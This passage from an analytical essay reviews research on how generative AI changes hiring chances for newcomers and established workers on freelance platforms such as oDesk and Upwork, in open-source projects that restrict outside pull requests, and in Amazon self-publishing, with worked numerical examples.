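By a rough calculation, such a trial could pay for itself. Suppose a client with a $108 job pays three applicants to do the first tenth of it. The work of the two who aren't hired is wasted, which costs the client about $22. A standard deviation of ability is worth $52 to the client, so if ability follows a bell curve and the trial reveals it perfectly, the best of three applicants is worth about $44 more than one picked at random. The client gains if comparing the three takes less than $22 worth of time, but for a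 job that lasts a few hours, it might well take more.

Standard tests are cheaper, but they have a weak record. oDesk offered about 300 of them, in subjects such as written English and programming. The newcomers in Pallais's experiment had passed nearly three each on average, yet only 12% of those without a review from Pallais found work in the next two months. They might have done worse without the tests, but passing tests was clearly no substitute for a review. Tests can also miss what clients care about. In Pallais's detailed comments, the only item that clearly affected later earnings was whether the worker had met the deadline, though that item also came first in the comment. Applicants can also now ask an AI for the answers to an unsupervised multiple-choice test.

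There is better evidence for certification by someone with a reputation to lose. On oDesk, established workers ran agencies that vouched for newcomers in return for a share of their earnings. Pallais cites Stanton and Thomas (2012), who found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it. Membership brought no further advantage once workers had their own reviews. AI can't easily imitate this endorsement, but a newcomer has to find an agency willing to give it and then share the income.

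Work samples are harder to judge. Like a proposal, a sample made at home may be largely AI's work. That matters less if the client only wants a finished product and the worker will use the same AI on the job, but more if the worker will have to find the AI's mistakes. Watching an applicant do a small task would solve this problem but take up the client's time.

The best evidence on helping new workers is for paid work followed by an honest public review, which Pallais provided. Someone has to pay for that work, and a platform has more reason to pay than any single client, because it takes a fee from all of a worker's later jobs. But a platform charging 10% would have earned back only about $6.60 of Pallais's $17 within six months. A trial would cost the platform less if it produced something a client wanted, whereas Pallais had no use for the finished spreadsheets.

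## An established record: what clients on Upwork pay for

After the first client, a freelancer starts to build a record of reviews, finished projects and past employers. Whether AI favours incumbents or newcomers depends partly on how much clients value that record. On Freelancer.com, reputation counted for more after ChatGPT, but evidence from Upwork suggests the opposite. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their lead, and work shifted towards freelancers who charged less.

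### Four parts of a profile

In March 2026, Siddiq and Zhang collected every profile they could find by searching Upwork, about 200,000. They kept only freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022, so everyone in the sample was active around the time ChatGPT came out. These freelancers won about two contracts a quarter on average, but in just over half of all cases, a freelancer won none that quarter.

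The researchers split each profile into four parts:

- **Self-presentation** is the freelancer's title, description, skill tags and country.
- **Credentials** are education, jobs held outside Upwork and a portfolio of projects.
- **Reputation** is past Upwork contracts, clients' comments and scores, and badges such as "Top Rated".
- **Price** is the hourly rate that the freelancer posts.

The first three are signs of what economists call human capital, the skills and experience that make a worker productive. Most of this information is text, so Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to turn it into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For each quarter, they fitted a formula that uses all four parts of the profile to predict how many contracts a freelancer wins. It explains about a third of the variation in contracts between freelancers.

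To divide the credit for each prediction among the four parts, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. A made-up example with two parts shows how it works:

1. Knowing nothing about a freelancer, the formula predicts the average, 2 contracts.
2. With only the freelancer's reputation it predicts 5, with only the price it predicts 3, and with both it predicts 5.5.
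3. Reputation adds 3 contracts if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes after price. Its Shapley value is the average, 2.75.
4. Price adds 1 contract if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.75.
5. The two values add up to 3.5, which is exactly the difference between 5.5 and 2.

Averaging over the possible orders matters because the parts overlap. For instance, people with excellent reviews may also charge more, and without averaging, whichever part came first would get the credit for both. With four parts, Siddiq and Zhang had to fit 16 versions of the formula for each quarter, one for every combination of parts. A part gets a negative value if it lowers the prediction.

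### What changed after ChatGPT

AI exposure here is the share of an occupation's tasks that a chatbot alone could cut to half the time or less. Translation scores highest, at 0.8, followed by most kinds of writing at about 0.6. Accounting scores 0.2 and audio production zero. The table shows how the most exposed category changed after ChatGPT's release relative to an unexposed one:

| | Whole period after release | Last four quarters |
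|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Contribution of credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Contribution of reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of freelancers with high rates | −3.2% | −7.9% |

Siddiq and Zhang assume that the effect rises in proportion to exposure. The average freelancer's exposure is about a third of the maximum, so the changes for a typical freelancer would be about a third as large.

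The last two rows compare people within the same level of exposure. A freelancer has a strong profile if the three human-capital parts put them in the top half for predicted demand before ChatGPT. If freelancers with strong profiles used to win 50% more work than the others, a 6.2% narrowing would reduce their lead to about 41%, and a 10.3% narrowing would reduce it to about 35%.

Before ChatGPT's release, freelancers with high rates also won more contracts than cheaper ones. This lead shrank afterward, although the 3.2% decrease for the whole period could easily be due to chance. The lead should have grown if clients had stopped trusting the rest of the profile and begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality.

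### Why a strong record might lose value

Siddiq and Zhang interpret these shifts as commoditization of labour. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) set out the theory in *The Commoditization of Labor*, which is about ordinary employment and doesn't discuss AI. Their examples include fast-food kitchens, call centres and warehouses. They cite research on retail warehouses, where devices that tell workers what to fetch cut training from two or three weeks to two or three days.

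In their model, a job consists of many tasks. Some depend on the worker's know-how, and the firm has standardized the others so that anyone can do them equally well. If *s* is the standardized share, *z* the quality of the firm's technology and *w* the worker's know-how, the job's output is *z*^*s* × *w*^(1−*s*). The table compares workers with know-how of 4 and 1 at a firm whose technology has a quality of 4:

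| Share of tasks standardized | Output of the stronger worker | Output of the weaker worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 4 | 3.5 |

Commoditization differs from automation in that a person still does every task. But the firm can now accept almost any applicant, so it fills vacancies quickly and loses little when somebody quits. This gives it more power over pay, and wages can fall even as each worker produces more. Fukui and colleagues simulate what happens when the largest US firms raise the standardized share of their work from 50% to about 63%. Output per worker at these firms rises by more than 25%, while pay falls by about 8%.

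This result depends on which firms standardize. If all firms are identical and standardize to the same degree, workers can find another job as easily as firms can find another worker, and the labour share stays the same. The labour share falls when the firms with the best technology standardize more than the rest.

The result also requires jobs that outlast the people in them, as when a restaurant replaces a cook who leaves. If a vacant job has no lasting value to the firm, standardization lowers output per worker and raises the labour share. Kim (2026) adds in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"* that the case would be stronger with direct evidence that large firms have standardized their work.

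This bargaining argument applies poorly to Upwork because a one-off translation is not a lasting job. A simpler argument applies better. Suppose a client values a strong translator's work at $200 and a weaker translator's at $120, and the weaker one charges $60. The strong translator can charge up to $140 before the client prefers the cheaper option. If AI raises the value of their work to $210 and $190, and the weaker translator still charges $60, the strong translator would lose the job by asking for $140 and can now charge only up to $80, even though their work has improved.

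This is the skill compression seen in trials of AI assistance, where the performance gap between more and less skilled workers narrows. In the example, the client gets the benefit, so commoditization could hurt skilled freelancers without confirming the hypothesis that owners gain.

### Fewer jobs, or less regard for skill?

The headline figure of 7.8% means that the three parts of the profile together now contribute less to the number of contracts predicted for translators, relative to people in unexposed work. It is based on Shapley values, which measure how far a part of the profile raises or lowers predicted demand. This contribution can fall without clients caring less about skill. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* presents the figure as a fall in how well human capital predicts who gets hired, which Shapley values don't measure.

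Suppose clients commission fewer translations but choose among translators exactly as before. The formula covers the whole platform, and translators can be identified from the titles, past jobs and reviews in their profiles, so it will predict fewer contracts for them. The Shapley values will assign that fall to the three parts that contain text. They will assign hardly any of it to price, because an hourly rate is a poor guide to occupation.

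Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four values must fall in total when demand falls, but they consider it informative that the three human-capital values fall almost equally while the value for price rises. The even fall is weak evidence because all three human-capital parts reveal what a person does for a living. The rise in the value for price is stronger evidence, but it has another possible explanation. Each quarter's formula treats price the same way for every category. If exposed freelancers charge less than average, and high rates became less attractive to clients across the whole platform, the value for price would rise for exposed freelancers even if their own clients had changed no more than anyone else's.

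The narrowing lead of strong profiles is better evidence of commoditization, because it comes from comparing strong and weak freelancers who face the same fall in demand. But part of the narrowing may come from how demand is measured. Siddiq and Zhang use the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, which keeps freelancers with no contracts in the calculation. If AI reduced everyone's work by a tenth, this measure would fall by about 9% for someone who used to win ten contracts a quarter, but by only about 3% for someone who used to win one every other quarter. The lead would seem to narrow by 6%, although both lost the same share of their work. Most freelancers differ less than these two in how many contracts they win, so the scale probably explains only part of the result.

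The changes could also be due to chance. The sample has nearly 50,000 people but only 102 job categories, so anything else that happened to translators after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. To test for this, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the categories 2,000 times. In 35% of the shuffles, the lead of strong profiles changed at least as much as it did in the actual data. For the last four quarters, the figure was 17%. For the lead of high-priced freelancers, the figures were 41% and 12%.

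Only 4.4% of the shuffles reproduced both shifts at once, and only 0.5% did so for the last four quarters. The 4.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated results that each have a one in five chance of occurring will coincide about 4% of the time. The 0.5% is more persuasive. Overall, the evidence for commoditization is weak for about the first two years after ChatGPT and moderately good for the period since the spring of 2025.

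### Old profiles, missing newcomers

Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only as it was in March 2026. They could reconstruct a freelancer's reputation in every earlier quarter from dated contracts and reviews, but not the description or the posted rate. This probably matters little for rates, since the freelancers with the highest rates in 2026 had mostly been the most expensive before ChatGPT too. It may matter more for descriptions, which are easier to rewrite, particularly with AI. The data also exclude people who closed their accounts before March 2026, who may include many of those who lost the most work.

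The sample also excludes newcomers, since everyone in it had won a contract in 2022. UCLA Anderson Review describes more work going to "cheaper, less-experienced freelancers who can use AI to up their game", but the data don't record who used AI, and even the freelancers with weaker profiles already had some record. The narrowing lead therefore shows at most that weaker incumbents gained on stronger ones, which can't confirm the catch-up hypothesis. Because the lead is measured in number of contracts rather than earnings, it also can't show whether the top freelancers' share of income fell.

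Another difficulty is that the exposure scores reflect what a chatbot could do with text, so graphic design counts as entirely unexposed and illustration as nearly so, even though image generators compete with both. Most software development scores only 0.05. The comparison therefore largely sets translators and writers against a group that includes designers and programmers.

This may partly explain why the results differ from those on Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert studied only coding jobs. If reputation became more valuable in coding and stayed the same in translation, Siddiq and Zhang's method would show its value falling in translation, because it measures every change relative to less exposed work. Galdin and Silbert could also see which applicants clients turned down on Freelancer.com, whereas Siddiq and Zhang could see only who got work on Upwork.

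### Did a good record protect anyone?

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), an earlier study of Upwork, addressed the same question more directly. It used data on about 80,000 freelancers to compare writers, editors and proofreaders with people in less affected work until five months after ChatGPT's release. Writers and editors started 2% fewer jobs a month, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, so graphic design was evidently less safe than its exposure score suggests.

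Hui and colleagues then checked whether success protected freelancers, and found no clear protection on any of six measures, including past income, the Top Rated badge and hourly rates. On most measures, the better freelancers seemed to lose more. A writer who had earned ten times as much as another before ChatGPT lost about one percentage point more in jobs and four points more in income, though the income figure could be due to chance. For designers and artists, the extra losses were about 2.5 points in jobs and 7.6 points in income, and both were statistically significant.

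*Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article by the same researchers, states that AI hit the most skilled freelancers disproportionately. Their original paper more accurately calls the evidence for this only "suggestive". Like Siddiq and Zhang, they use a scale on which busy freelancers can fall further than people who rarely find work. The paper concludes more firmly that a good record did not protect freelancers from losing work.

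They also noticed that the better freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much after AI arrived, like the translator who keeps asking for $140. This suggests that strong freelancers lost some work because they were slow to adjust their prices, and that they could win it back by accepting lower fees. Their income would then fall because of lower prices instead of fewer contracts.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) found much larger falls in the number of jobs on offer. After ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for work that is harder to automate. Posts for image-related work fell by 17% after image generators appeared. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data covered 1.4 million posts up to July 2023, and writing jobs fell the most. The published version of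 *Who Is AI Replacing?* adds that competition among freelancers increased as the number of posts fell.

The 2% fall in jobs per freelancer understates the loss, which partly explains why it is so much smaller than the 21% fall in posts. The 2% comes from a scale that compresses changes among people who have little work to begin with. Hui and colleagues also report that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level. The number of posts can also fall by more than the number of contracts because some posts never lead to a hire.

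The losses were limited to part of the market. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted job posts from a large platform into 116 kinds of skill and classified each skill as replaceable by ChatGPT, complementary to it or unaffected. Demand grew after ChatGPT's release only for the complementary and unaffected skills. This gave freelancers with an established record in writing a reason to look for other kinds of work.

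### Incumbents who change trades

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied job posts, bids and hires on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In the work closest to what ChatGPT does, jobs and bids both fell, but jobs fell further, so each remaining job attracted more bids. Competition grew most in programming.

The extra competition in programming came from freelancers already on the platform rather than new arrivals. They used ChatGPT to take on coding work that had previously required more training. Those who moved into programming disproportionately had higher ratings and higher earnings per bid, and they earned more as a result of moving.

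Established freelancers can therefore lose much of the value of their record in one trade and still do better than newcomers. A writer with 200 good reviews who starts to offer simple websites has no record in programming, but clients can see from the reviews that the writer meets deadlines and answers messages. A beginner with the same programming skill has no reviews to show this. AI lowered the skill needed to enter programming, but people who already had reviews were well placed to take advantage of it.

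These moves also affect the Upwork results. Siddiq and Zhang assigned each freelancer to the category listed in their 2026 profile, so a writer who had become a programmer by then counts as a programmer for the whole period. If successful writers were the most likely to switch and did well afterwards, their later contracts would increase the lead of strong profiles in programming, which counts as almost unexposed to AI. The lead in writing would then appear to shrink by comparison, even if clients who hire writers valued skill as much as before. Siddiq and Zhang think few people changed category, and argue that switching would make their estimates too small. That argument is reasonable for the overall fall in demand, but not for the lead of strong profiles if mainly strong freelancers switched.

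### When AI completes the whole project

All of these studies assume that a client will hire a person, and ask which one. That assumption was sound for most of the period they cover. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each.

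A rough calculation shows how this could change a client's decision. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and an attempt by AI costs $30, mostly for the client's time in checking the result. A client who tries AI first always pays the $30, and also pays the $200 if the attempt fails:

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Cost of hiring straight away |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $225 | $200 |
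| 15% | $200 | $200 |
| 41.3% | $147 | $200 |

Trying AI first wastes money if it succeeds on 2.5% of projects, but saves about a quarter of the cost if it succeeds on 41.3%. At the higher rate, only about 59 of every 100 projects reach a freelancer. This is automation rather than commoditization. The strong translator in the earlier example was competing with a weaker translator who charged $60, and is now also competing with an AI attempt that costs $30.

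The value of a record could rise or fall. The 59 projects that AI fails are probably harder than average, and clients may be more careful about whom they hire for them. The calculation also assumes that the client can recognize a failure. Someone who orders a contract in a language they can't read can't check the result for $30, and may prefer to pay a translator with a good reputation, even if that translator uses the same AI. In such work, a reputation could keep its value as a guarantee after the skill behind it has become common. A record offers much less protection when the client can judge the result at a glance, as with a product description.

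The Upwork data end in March 2026, eight months before Anthropic's result, so they can't show which of these effects is larger. The projects in the index may also differ from the typical small job on Upwork. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need data on both the projects clients no longer post and the contracts freelancers still win.

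## Open-source software: closing the door to unknown contributors

Programmers have long been able to build a reputation without a client or an employer by contributing to open-source software. Anyone may read and reuse its code, and many projects let strangers propose changes to it. In 2026, several well-known projects stopped accepting code from strangers or began to screen the people who offer it. AI had made changes much easier to write, but the maintainers who run these projects still had to check them.

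### A free apprenticeship

Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that also records who changed what. A newcomer often starts by writing code to fix an "issue", a problem that someone has reported. The newcomer then submits a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers review. They may point out mistakes and ask for a new version before they merge the change (add it to the project) or decline it. Robles and German (2026) explain in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that people who do this repeatedly learn how the project works and show that they are competent and committed. Some eventually become maintainers themselves.

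A newcomer to an open-source project contributes free code and gets free lessons from an expert, much as junior lawyers do routine work in return for training. Because the exchange is public, an employer can later see the code and how its author responded to criticism.

Programmers behave as if such a record helps them find work. *Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) studied about 22,900 GitHub users who moved to a new place, around a third of whom also changed jobs. During the period when the job changers were probably looking for work, their open-source activity was about 12% higher than that of people who moved for other reasons. The increase came mainly from projects in web development, data engineering and the best-paid programming languages, and included many first-time contributions. People who joined big technology companies showed no increase.

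There is less evidence on whether the record helps programmers get hired or earn more. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck cite a survey in which recruiting managers considered GitHub activity a stronger signal of technical ability and motivation than a résumé. They also cite research that linked significantly higher wages with valuable contributions to the Apache open-source projects. But able programmers might both contribute more and earn more, so the wage difference may overstate how much the record itself raises wages.

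### When writing is cheap and checking isn't

In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf points out that AI can generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one costs as much as before. A made-up example shows how this can hurt both the project and a careful newcomer:

1. A project's maintainers have ten hours a week for reviews, and each review takes an hour.
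2. Before AI, a pull request takes a newcomer a day to prepare. Eight arrive each week, and four are good. The maintainers review all eight and merge the four.
3. AI cuts the newcomer's work to ten minutes. Now 40 arrive each week, and six are good.
4. The maintainers still have time for only ten. If they can't tell which are good without reading them, they find 1.5 good ones on average.

The project merges fewer good changes, even though it receives more of them. A careful newcomer's chance of getting a review has fallen from 100% to 25%.

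Maintainers could once choose quickly among contributions because a substantial change implied substantial effort. AI has weakened that signal, much as it weakened the signal from tailored applications on Freelancer.com. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) points out that effort used to indicate both the quality of the code and the potential of the person. Even a weak first attempt could be worth an hour of a maintainer's time if its author seemed likely to stay. The makers of the programming language Zig call this bet on people "contributor poker". They ban AI-written contributions partly because reviewing them doesn't help anyone become a better contributor.

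### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Maintainers often call low-quality AI-generated contributions "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories (places where projects store their code) for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled with words such as "slop" or "AI spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 contributors. The first was from July 2024. There were only 13 in September 2025, but there were 342 in May 2026 and almost as many in each of the next two months, when the data end.

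The projects merged fewer than 1% of these pull requests, and a typical rejection took about six hours. Contributors disclosed their AI use from the start in 13.9% of cases, and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

The most common reasons maintainers gave were that the author had broken the project's AI policy (141 cases), that the changes made no sense (122) and that the pull request looked AI-generated (117). Other pull requests duplicated someone else's (76), lacked evidence of testing (67) or didn't fix the problem (64). Raskin and colleagues write that most pull requests received no explanation, but their table lists only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the total.

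Some of this screening could turn away honest beginners. In 82 cases, maintainers objected to the contributor's profile, for example because a new account had opened many pull requests at once. Beginners have new accounts too, and their clumsy code can look like AI's. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken some inexperienced people's work for slop. Contributors protested in only 4% of cases, but a discouraged beginner might leave without protesting.

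The study is good evidence that complaints rose sharply, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and two of those repositories accounted for 42% of them. The true number is probably higher, since many maintainers reject poor AI code without using any of these words. But some of the rise in complaints may come from the word "slop" becoming fashionable.

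### Vouching, invitations and closed projects

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto maintains Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer. Hashimoto, posting as mitchellh, wrote that AI had removed the natural barrier that let projects trust strangers by default. As Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, reports, Hashimoto's answer was a system called Vouch, which any project can adopt. At Ghostty it works like this:

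1. A newcomer opens a discussion and explains briefly what they want to change and why. They have to write this themselves, without AI.
2. A maintainer who approves replies with the command "!vouch".
3. The newcomer can now submit pull requests without asking permission each time.
4. If anyone else submits a pull request, the system closes it automatically.
5. Maintainers can "denounce" people who repeatedly break the rules or submit poor work. Their names go on a public list, and bots close whatever they submit to the project afterwards.

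Ghostty allows contributors to write code with AI as long as they can explain it without AI. A maintainer must also vouch for them, even if they contributed before the vouching system existed. Maintainers can read a request for vouching much faster than they can read code, but an AI could write the request too, and the ban on AI-written requests is hard to enforce.

Projects can also combine their lists. Someone trusted by one project then doesn't need a separate endorsement from every other, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by a developer called rosslazer, describes scoring people by who has vouched for them, with more weight given to endorsements from popular projects. If projects used such scores to admit people, a first endorsement would lead to others, which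 is a form of cumulative advantage. Newcomers would depend heavily on getting that first endorsement, as oDesk's freelancers depended on a first review.

Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, used to accept bug fixes from outsiders. In January 2026, OpenAI limited contributions to people it had invited to work on important problems, and said it would close other pull requests without review. OpenAI's *Contributing*, a later version of the rules, bars outside code altogether. OpenAI says that reviewing an outsider's change can take longer than fixing the problem directly, because Codex makes writing the code fairly easy.

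The Ladybird web browser project stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June 2026 and closed those already waiting. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, argues that the effort behind a contribution used to be a reasonable sign of good faith, and that a browser needs such a sign because an attacker could hide a security flaw in a plausible change. Kling adds that many of Ladybird's maintainers started out by sending changes to open-source projects.

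GitHub has made such restrictions easier to apply. In February 2026, it introduced settings that let a project turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators, who can already change its code (GitHub, 2026). In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, with exemptions for trusted people. Since August, organizations have been able to apply the cap to all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

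GitHub warned in the Eternal September article that restrictions "can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith". The risk depends on the restriction. A cap on pull requests hardly affects a beginner who sends one careful pull request but stops someone who sends 30, while switching off pull requests shuts out both.

Some projects are instead trying to protect contributing as a way for beginners to learn. The game engine Godot (2026) plans to stop people with three or fewer merged pull requests from adding features without permission, so that they start with bug fixes and documentation. It also plans to require people to write nearly all their code themselves. Its maintainers say that reviewing is rewarding when they are teaching a possible future maintainer, and demoralizing when their feedback only goes into a machine. LLVM, a set of tools for building programming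 languages, forbids using AI to fix its "good first issues", which it sets aside for beginners to learn from.

Complete closure still seems to be rare. Robles and German cite a study in which only 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks) had any policy on AI contributions. They combined these policies with a volunteer-compiled list to get 209 projects, 42 of which banned AI contributions. Of those 42, 34 gave the burden on maintainers as a reason. The combined list isn't a representative sample, and a ban on AI code still leaves people free to submit their own. The rules are also recent. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) covers 67 prominent projects and communities with AI rules, about half of which adopted them in November 2025 or later.

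### Why maintainers need outside code less

AI coding agents also help maintainers. Robles and German describe projects, including Codex, Ladybird and Ghostty, whose maintainers use agents heavily but restrict code from outsiders, whether or not it was written with AI. They call these projects stewardship communities, in which a small core writes the software while everyone else reports problems and suggests improvements.

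Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to fix a bug and one hour to review a newcomer's fix. The newcomer saves the maintainer three hours and learns from the review. If an AI agent cuts the maintainer's own work to half an hour, reviewing the newcomer's fix takes half an hour longer than fixing the bug without them, so the maintainer now loses time by teaching the newcomer.

The project may still gain if enough newcomers stay. If each newcomer needs two reviews and one in 50 becomes a maintainer, the project spends 50 extra hours to find each new maintainer, which is worthwhile if that person later contributes hundreds. But if AI attracts so many casual submissions that only one in 1,000 stays, the project spends 1,000 hours. A filter that finds the people likely to stay is then much more useful than one that only reduces the number of pull requests.

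Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source communities at GitHub, suggests that maintainers close pull requests that ignore the guidelines, review the rest, and mentor only people who come back and respond thoughtfully to feedback. This saves maintainers time, but newcomers have to do more unpaid work before anyone mentors them, which is easier for people with savings or a well-paid job.

A project that shuts newcomers out may not notice the loss at first, because most outsiders contribute little code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but supplied under 2% of the changes. With AI agents, a few maintainers can keep a project active while nobody learns to replace them. A company like OpenAI can hire new engineers, but a volunteer project may have no one to take over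 when a maintainer leaves. Robles and German also expect maintainers to admit people who resemble them or whom they already know. They don't measure either effect, and say the consequences may take years to appear.

### How newcomers have fared

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 of GitHub's most popular software projects from July 2021 to June 2025. It examines issues that maintainers had labelled as suitable for beginners, and the pull requests newcomers submitted to solve them. A newcomer here is anyone submitting their first pull request to that project, so some were experienced programmers.

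| Year to June | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all issues labelled as good first issues | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.57% |
| Share of good first issues that newcomers tried to solve | 28.9% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| Share of newcomers' pull requests merged | 61.9% | 48.5% | 42.2% |

Newcomers were as interested as before, but projects offered fewer beginners' tasks and merged a smaller share of the solutions. Newcomers also wrote longer descriptions of their changes, with most of the increase coming soon after ChatGPT's release, but changes with longer descriptions were no more likely to be merged.

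The merge rate can fall even when able newcomers do as well as ever. Suppose maintainers merge 62 of 100 careful pull requests. If 47 careless ones arrive as well and all fail, the rate drops to 42%. Extra submissions don't explain the drop in these projects, though, because Hoshikawa and colleagues' breakdown by type of task implies that newcomers submitted fewer of these pull requests, about 250 in the year to June 2025 compared with about 300 in the year to June 2023. The number merged fell from about 180 to about 100. Careless submissions may have replaced careful ones, maintainers may have had less time to help, or more people may have competed for each task.

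AI's role in the decline is uncertain. The data end before the sharp rise in submissions flagged as slop and before the restrictions of 2026, so neither can explain the decline. Hoshikawa and colleagues found only anecdotal links to AI. For example, Godot labelled no issues "good first issue" for 17 months, and during that time it changed its guidelines to reduce spam.

Rahman and colleagues cite a second study, of 294 repositories, by Afroz and colleagues, who used a statistical model to estimate the effect of the influx of AI contributions. They estimated that the merge rate of people who contributed only once was about 18% lower than it would have been without the influx. An increase in careless pull requests could explain the result here, because the total number of pull requests did rise.

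Rahman and colleagues' survey suggests that newcomers can still earn a reviewer's trust. The 239 respondents, who had all reviewed code, didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They cared more about how a newcomer took part in the review than about the newcomer's profile. But these are stated intentions, and a newcomer can show engagement only if a maintainer starts the conversation.

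### What is still open to beginners

An open-source licence has never guaranteed the right to contribute. Robles and German note that some projects restricted coding to a small group long before AI. Even open projects were harder to contribute to in the days of mailing lists. According to GitHub's Eternal September article, people had to learn a community's customs and format their changes correctly before anyone would look at them. This filtered out people who weren't serious, but it also excluded many who might have contributed. GitHub's pull requests and "good first issue" labels later made contributing much easier, so the 2026 restrictions partly undo a fairly recent change.

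Codex and Ladybird still welcome bug reports and technical discussion from outsiders. Finding the cause of a difficult bug takes skill, and OpenAI considers this kind of help more valuable than code. It may do less for a career, though, because by GitHub's own account, its idea of a contribution still leans heavily toward writing code. Since June 2026, projects on GitHub have also been able to close this route by restricting new issues to collaborators (GitHub, 2026).

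AI can also replace some of the teaching. Ghostty encourages contributors to question an AI agent about its code until they understand the effects of a change. Beginners who once needed a patient maintainer can now get an explanation at any hour. If AI also made reviewing take much less of maintainers' time, projects could reopen to unknown contributors. But an AI reviewer can't recommend a newcomer to an employer or decide to trust them with the project.

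Anyone can still start a project, and AI makes that easier too, but getting people to use it is harder. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examines 908,417 people who had contributed to packages, pieces of software that other programs can build on. In 63% of cases, no other package depended on the one they had worked on, even after five years. Someone whose package goes unused can show an employer the code, but not a maintainer's approval of it.

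Among people who already publish packages, Ibrahim and Zaki found no sign that AI had changed who succeeds. Some people repeatedly did better than others, but only about a fifth of this persistence came from lasting differences between them, which could be skill or fame. The rest faded over time, as if one success had briefly helped the next. Lasting differences mattered more after ChatGPT's release, but their importance had grown by about as much in an earlier group whose careers simply got longer. Subtracting that earlier growth leaves an estimated change of +0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plausible range is −0.22 to +0.23, so AI could still have helped or hurt established people considerably.

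### Careers after the restrictions

The new rules are well documented, but nobody has measured their effect on careers. People whom Codex or Ladybird turn away may contribute elsewhere or learn the same things in a job, though first jobs in programming have become scarcer too. Employers may also have stopped trusting GitHub profiles, since AI can now write the code on them. Access to open source would then matter less for finding work, although newcomers would still lose the training. A record from before 2022, which no newcomer can acquire, might gain value because employers know its owner built it without today's AI.

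Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the later jobs of people who tried to join a project shortly before and after it closed with those of people who approached similar projects that stayed open. But the best public record of open-source careers has a gap from 8 October 2025, when, Ibrahim and Zaki report, GitHub removed authors' details for individual code changes from its public data stream, just as the number of flagged pull requests began to climb. Researchers can still count pull requests, but they can't extend the same career histories beyond that date.

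## Amazon e-books: more titles, and who still earns

An author can sell an e-book without anyone's permission, whereas a programmer needs a maintainer's approval to contribute to someone else's project. Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, lists almost any book at almost no cost, including a first novel by an unknown. Writing the book used to be the main obstacle, and AI can now do most of the writing.

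Two studies measured the result, and their findings seem at first to conflict. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that readers gained slightly from the extra books and that established authors published more than before. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that in most genres, self-published fiction without any AI text now earns less in its first three months on sale.

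### Three times as many books

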